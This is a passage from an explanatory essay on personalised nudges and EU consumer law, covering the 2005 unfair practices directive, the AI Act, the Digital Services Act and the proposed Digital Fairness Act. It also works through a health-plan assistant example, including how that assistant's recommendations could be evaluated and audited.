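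Carl's midnight guitar offer is a harder case. The shop's timing changed nothing if he would have bought the guitar anyway. Otherwise, it may have distorted his decision under the directive, but paying a fair price for something he had long wanted is hardly significant harm under the AI Act. Telling him about the timing might not settle the matter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on subliminal techniques also covers people who know about the technique but cannot resist it.

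### Proving it for one person

Of every hundred customers like Carl, 90 buy at midnight and 60 would buy in the afternoon. If nobody would buy only in the afternoon, the timing caused 30 of the 90 midnight purchases. For any one buyer, the probability that it changed his decision is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.90 = 1/3,

where *p*₁ is the chance of buying at midnight and *p*₀ the chance of buying in the afternoon. A court that required each buyer to show that the timing probably changed his decision would reject all 90 claims, although the shop had caused 30 of the sales. Dropping the assumption doesn't rescue the buyers. Only 40 of the hundred would have turned the offer down in the afternoon, so the timing can't have caused more than 40 of the 90 purchases.

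If the guitar is overpriced by $200, 70 customers buy it at midnight and 5 buy it in the afternoon. The timing therefore caused at least 65 of the 70 midnight purchases, and every buyer would win a legal claim, including any who would have overpaid anyway.

Under this formula, the better a company's personalised system is at finding people who were already likely to buy, the closer *p*₀ comes to *p*₁ and the weaker each customer's case becomes. The answer also depends on which alternative "otherwise" refers to. The midnight offer may have made no difference to Carl compared with an afternoon offer, but it may have brought his purchase forward by six months compared with no offer.

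The directive avoids some of these difficulties because a regulator doesn't have to prove what any particular person would have done. The regulator only has to show that the practice is likely to distort the decisions of the average consumer, or of the average member of the group the trader is targeting. The European Union adds that this "is not a statistical test", so judges can use their own sense of how a typical person would react. They can also stop a practice without proof of loss or of any intention to mislead. Traders still have some protection, because the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013) that a practice is misleading only if it can change a transactional decision, though it read that term to include any decision directly related to whether to buy.

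The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", a description Carl does not fit at midnight. But the directive requires courts judging whether a practice is aggressive to consider its timing, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A shop that targeted people in the week after a bereavement might well meet that description, but ordinary tiredness and loneliness may not be grave enough. If software picks a different hour for every customer, it is also hard to say which group's average member a judge should consider. The best evidence would often be the company's own holdback experiments.

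### Rules that don't depend on a changed decision

The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act relies less on this question. It forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A platform could argue that the word "otherwise" implies that deception must also affect decisions, but nobody has to identify a choice that a user would have made differently.

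The act goes further on feeds, requiring platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, so Lena's video app could not lawfully pass off its ranking as a plain list of new clips. The largest platforms must also offer a version of each feed that isn't based on profiling. Lena is entitled to that version even if the personalised feed shows her what she would have picked herself.

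Courts and regulators have begun to apply these rules. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed not based on profiling and to keep that setting when they reopened the app. That December, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its paid "verified" badges could deceive users about who was behind an account.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the ban on deceptive interfaces applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. It would keep the directive's general test and ban all traders from using manipulative interfaces.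 As of December 2026, it is still a proposal, and its rules would apply a year after they entered into force.

| Rule | Does it require a changed decision? | Does it require harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 directive, general test | Yes, actual or likely | No proof of loss needed to stop the practice |
| AI Act, manipulative techniques | Yes | Yes, significant and at least reasonably likely |
| Digital Services Act, deceptive interfaces | Not expressly, if the interface deceives or manipulates | No |
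| Digital Services Act, feed without profiling | No | No |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, blacklist | No | No |

The blacklist in the last row lists ten designs that would be unlawful in all circumstances. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Banning these repeated attempts would limit one burden of hypernudges, which is that declining one suggestion brings another.

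The proposal would also make the general test easier to apply to feeds. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision. A regulator could then ask whether an app had distorted Lena's decision to keep watching, even though she bought nothing. They also welcome the proposal's recognition that circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make people vulnerable. But the circumstances must again be grave enough to impair judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article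 on advertising omits it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

She mainly criticises the approach to addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, for which companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring such features to be off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Of the consultation respondents who supported action on addictive design, 58 per cent wanted users to opt in. That group is unlikely to represent the public, but the evidence on defaults supports her point, since many people who would never have turned autoplay on will not bother to turn it off.

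*Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026) describes a rule for shopping agents in Article 26. Each user would have to say at the start whether the agent must ask before every purchase, only before some (for example, those above a certain price), or never. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the user had chosen. Providers funded by commissions would therefore have to interrupt the user at each purchase, which providers funded by subscriptions could avoid with the user's permission.

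### Active choice and ranking weights

Article 26 would require users to make an active choice of setting before the agent starts work. This addresses the problem that people can end up with a default they never thought about. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the philosopher Philipp Koralus points out that a pension form with no default and evenly worded options doesn't steer people the way a default does, although the order of the options might still favour one. He also doubts Sunstein's claim that nudges are inevitable. Researchers have to work hard to find large, systematic framing effects, and some fade with practice. For example, experienced traders are less prone to overvalue things just because they own them.

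The economist Gabriel Carroll and colleagues reported in 2009 that requiring new workers at an American company to say yes or no to the retirement plan raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with asking them to sign up. Like the figures for automatic enrolment, this result doesn't show how many of the additional members were better off.

Requiring an active choice takes up everyone's time. In the earlier pension example, automatic enrolment gave 950 of 1,000 workers their considered choice, and only 100 had to fill in a form. If all 1,000 had to fill in the form and chose well, everyone would get their considered choice. That would take 900 more forms to correct 50 outcomes, or 18 forms per correction. At twenty minutes a form, each correction would take six hours. This may be reasonable for a pension but not for cookie settings. Active choice also does little for someone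 like Joe in the cafeteria, who has no settled preference.

User-set goals and ranking weights address a different problem, which is that a system has to guess from people's behaviour what they want. A user might tell a video app that she wants to learn Spanish, or give more weight to recent posts than to popular ones. The experiment described earlier, which based recommendations on people's ideal preferences, is encouraging evidence for user-set goals.

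Weights are less promising because, as Mills points out, users can adjust only what the company lets them. Suppose a feed has weights for popularity, recency and similarity to past clicks, but the user wants to see more of her friends. She can raise the weight on recency, but that will bring up everyone's new posts, not just her friends'. No combination of the three weights expresses what she wants. She may also spend hours adjusting them and have no way to tell whether the feed has improved.

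### Self-nudging

People can also become their own choice architects, which Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, call self-nudging. For example, people keep their pills beside their toothbrush, leave their phone in another room at breakfast, or leave their credit card at home when considering a large purchase. To do this deliberately, a person has to know what in her surroundings triggers the behaviour and how to change it. Policymakers would supply that knowledge instead of arranging the surroundings themselves.

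Self-nudging addresses conflicts of interest because the person who sets the target also lives with the result. It also works in places that public officials can't reach, such as people's own kitchens. However, Reijula and Hertwig acknowledge that research on voluntary self-control strategies, from saving loose change to joining Weight Watchers, shows mixed results and that many people give up.

Experiments on ordinary nudges can't fill this gap. Reijula and Hertwig checked 14 studies in which researchers moved food around to change what people ate, and found that the researchers had never told participants about the changes or explained why they might work. Those studies show that people eat more fruit when somebody else puts it within reach, but not whether people who hide their own biscuits, and so know where they are, will eat fewer.

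Software could make self-nudges easier to keep. Suppose Carl tells his phone to hold any purchase over $500 until the following afternoon, and he then decides as he would have if the offer had come at that time. If a hundred people like him did this, the number buying the overpriced guitar would fall from 70 to 5. But the number buying the fairly priced one would also fall, from 90 to 60, and some of the 30 who no longer bought it might have been very happy with it. They would have chosen that risk themselves, though, rather than having the shop choose it for them.

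### Disclosures and questions

Personalisation makes a nudge harder to criticise in public. Koralus argues that if one shopper sees a sugar warning and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to discuss. If everybody gets different nudges, they may share only a general notice that their software "may contain nudges in the public interest", which he thinks would be as useless as a cookie banner.

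A more useful disclosure would be specific to the person and the decision. A website could tell a customer, "The insurer pays us $80 if you pick this plan, and the next one covers the same care for $300 less," instead of saying that it may receive commissions. Evidence that such messages change decisions is weak. The personal fuel-cost labels in the car experiment did no better on average than standard ones, though the average is a poor measure of a label that should influence only some people.

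These disclosures require personal data, and someone has to choose which fact each person sees. A company that chose the true fact most likely to change a customer's mind would be steering her again. It could instead always disclose the fact with the most money at stake for her, and an outsider could check whether it had followed that rule.

Koralus wants assistants to ask questions that help people think, as in Socratic dialogue, instead of leading them toward an answer. He worries that without help, people may find modern life too complicated to act effectively, but that software that frames all their choices could become an "autocomplete for life". He is also concerned about people's ability to adapt. For much of the twentieth century, many workers could ignore their pension because their employer promised them a fixed income in retirement. When those schemes disappeared, doing nothing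 became a mistake. A default that suits people now could also become a mistake, and those who never thought about it may not notice.

A central set of criteria would also attract manipulation. Companies already pay agencies to help them appear in ChatGPT's answers, and they would have more reason to do so if one assistant's criteria determined what millions of people bought.

The closest evidence comes from the mathematics students in Turkey, who did better in the exam after practising with a tutor that gave hints than with one that gave answers. That is some reason to prefer questions to answers, but the students were learning methods rather than working out what they wanted. Questions also take time and can steer people. "Could you cope with a $6,000 bill?" and "Would you like to save $900 a year?" might be about the same two insurance plans but lead a person to choose different plans.

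### An assistant for choosing a health plan

Suppose Hannah has to pick a health plan for next year, and an assistant helps her. It begins with four questions:

1. Which doctors and medicines does she want to keep?
2. How much care does she expect to need in an ordinary year?
3. What is the most she could pay in one year, including premiums, without borrowing?
4. Does she want a recommendation, a shortlist or only the figures?

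Hannah expects to need $1,000 of care. The assistant adds an estimate that people her age have a 10 per cent chance of a bad year in which they need $20,000 of care, and lets her change that estimate. Three plans cover her doctor and medicines. Under each, she pays for her care up to the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest.

| Plan | Premium | Deductible | Total cost in an ordinary year | Total cost in a bad year | Average cost |
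|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $2,400 | $6,000 | $3,400 | $8,400 | $3,900 |
| Standard | $3,300 | $1,500 | $4,300 | $4,800 | $4,350 |
| Plus | $3,600 | $1,500 | $4,600 | $5,100 | $4,650 |

The assistant removes any plan that could cost more than Hannah's limit and ranks the rest by average cost. It recommends Standard if she could pay at most $6,000, and Basic if she could pay $10,000. Plus never comes first, because it costs $300 more than Standard in both kinds of year and offers nothing extra. The ranking does not use commissions, Hannah's clicks, or the plan she would probably pick by herself. If she picked Plus last year, a system that predicted her unaided choice might well recommend Plus.

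Because her answer about the limit is so important, the assistant checks it by asking whether she would pay $900 more in an ordinary year to save $3,600 in a bad one. If she says no but has set a limit of $6,000, her answers conflict. The assistant then shows her both plans and explains the conflict, without recommending either plan. It can add that Basic is cheaper on average unless the chance of a bad year is above 20 per cent.

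The assistant should stay silent in other situations too. If Hannah is already in the plan it would recommend, it doesn't invite her to review her options. If she picks Plus after seeing that it costs $300 more, it doesn't ask whether she is sure. It contacts her again only if something relevant changes, such as her doctor leaving the plan. It sends one reminder before the deadline, at a time she picked, and only if she hasn't decided.

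If the assistant's owner took commissions and put Plus first without saying so, a European regulator could argue that this was likely to distort the average customer's decision, even if Hannah would have picked Plus anyway. The stricter rule on conflicts of interest, Article 26, might not help her. Legal 500 reports that it would not cover financial services, which generally include insurance under EU consumer law. The exclusion is unfortunate because insurance is hard to compare and a bad choice can be expensive.

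To find out whether the assistant helped, its owner could randomly assign customers to three groups. One would see an ordinary list of plans, another would answer the questions and then see the same list, and the third would use the full assistant. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the questions alone. The share of people who followed the recommendation would be a poor measure of success, because it includes people who would have chosen the same plan anyway.

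A better measure is how many people end up in a plan like Plus, which almost anyone would consider a mistake. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 customers pick Plus from the list, but only 50 do so with the assistant, and the other 150 move to Standard. Those 150 save a total of $45,000, or $45 for each person who used the assistant. If using the assistant takes everyone an extra 15 minutes, and people value their time at $20 an hour, the cost is $5 each.

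That calculation leaves out customers who move between Basic and Standard, for whom neither plan is clearly a mistake. The researchers could ask them a few weeks later what they would owe if they fell seriously ill. A customer who is shocked to learn that Basic could leave her with $6,000 in medical bills did not make an informed choice, even if she stays healthy all year and saves $900.

Regulators could also test the assistant by entering the same answers for thousands of invented customers, changing only the customer's browsing history or which insurer pays a commission. If the order of the plans changed, something other than Hannah's answers would be affecting her recommendation.
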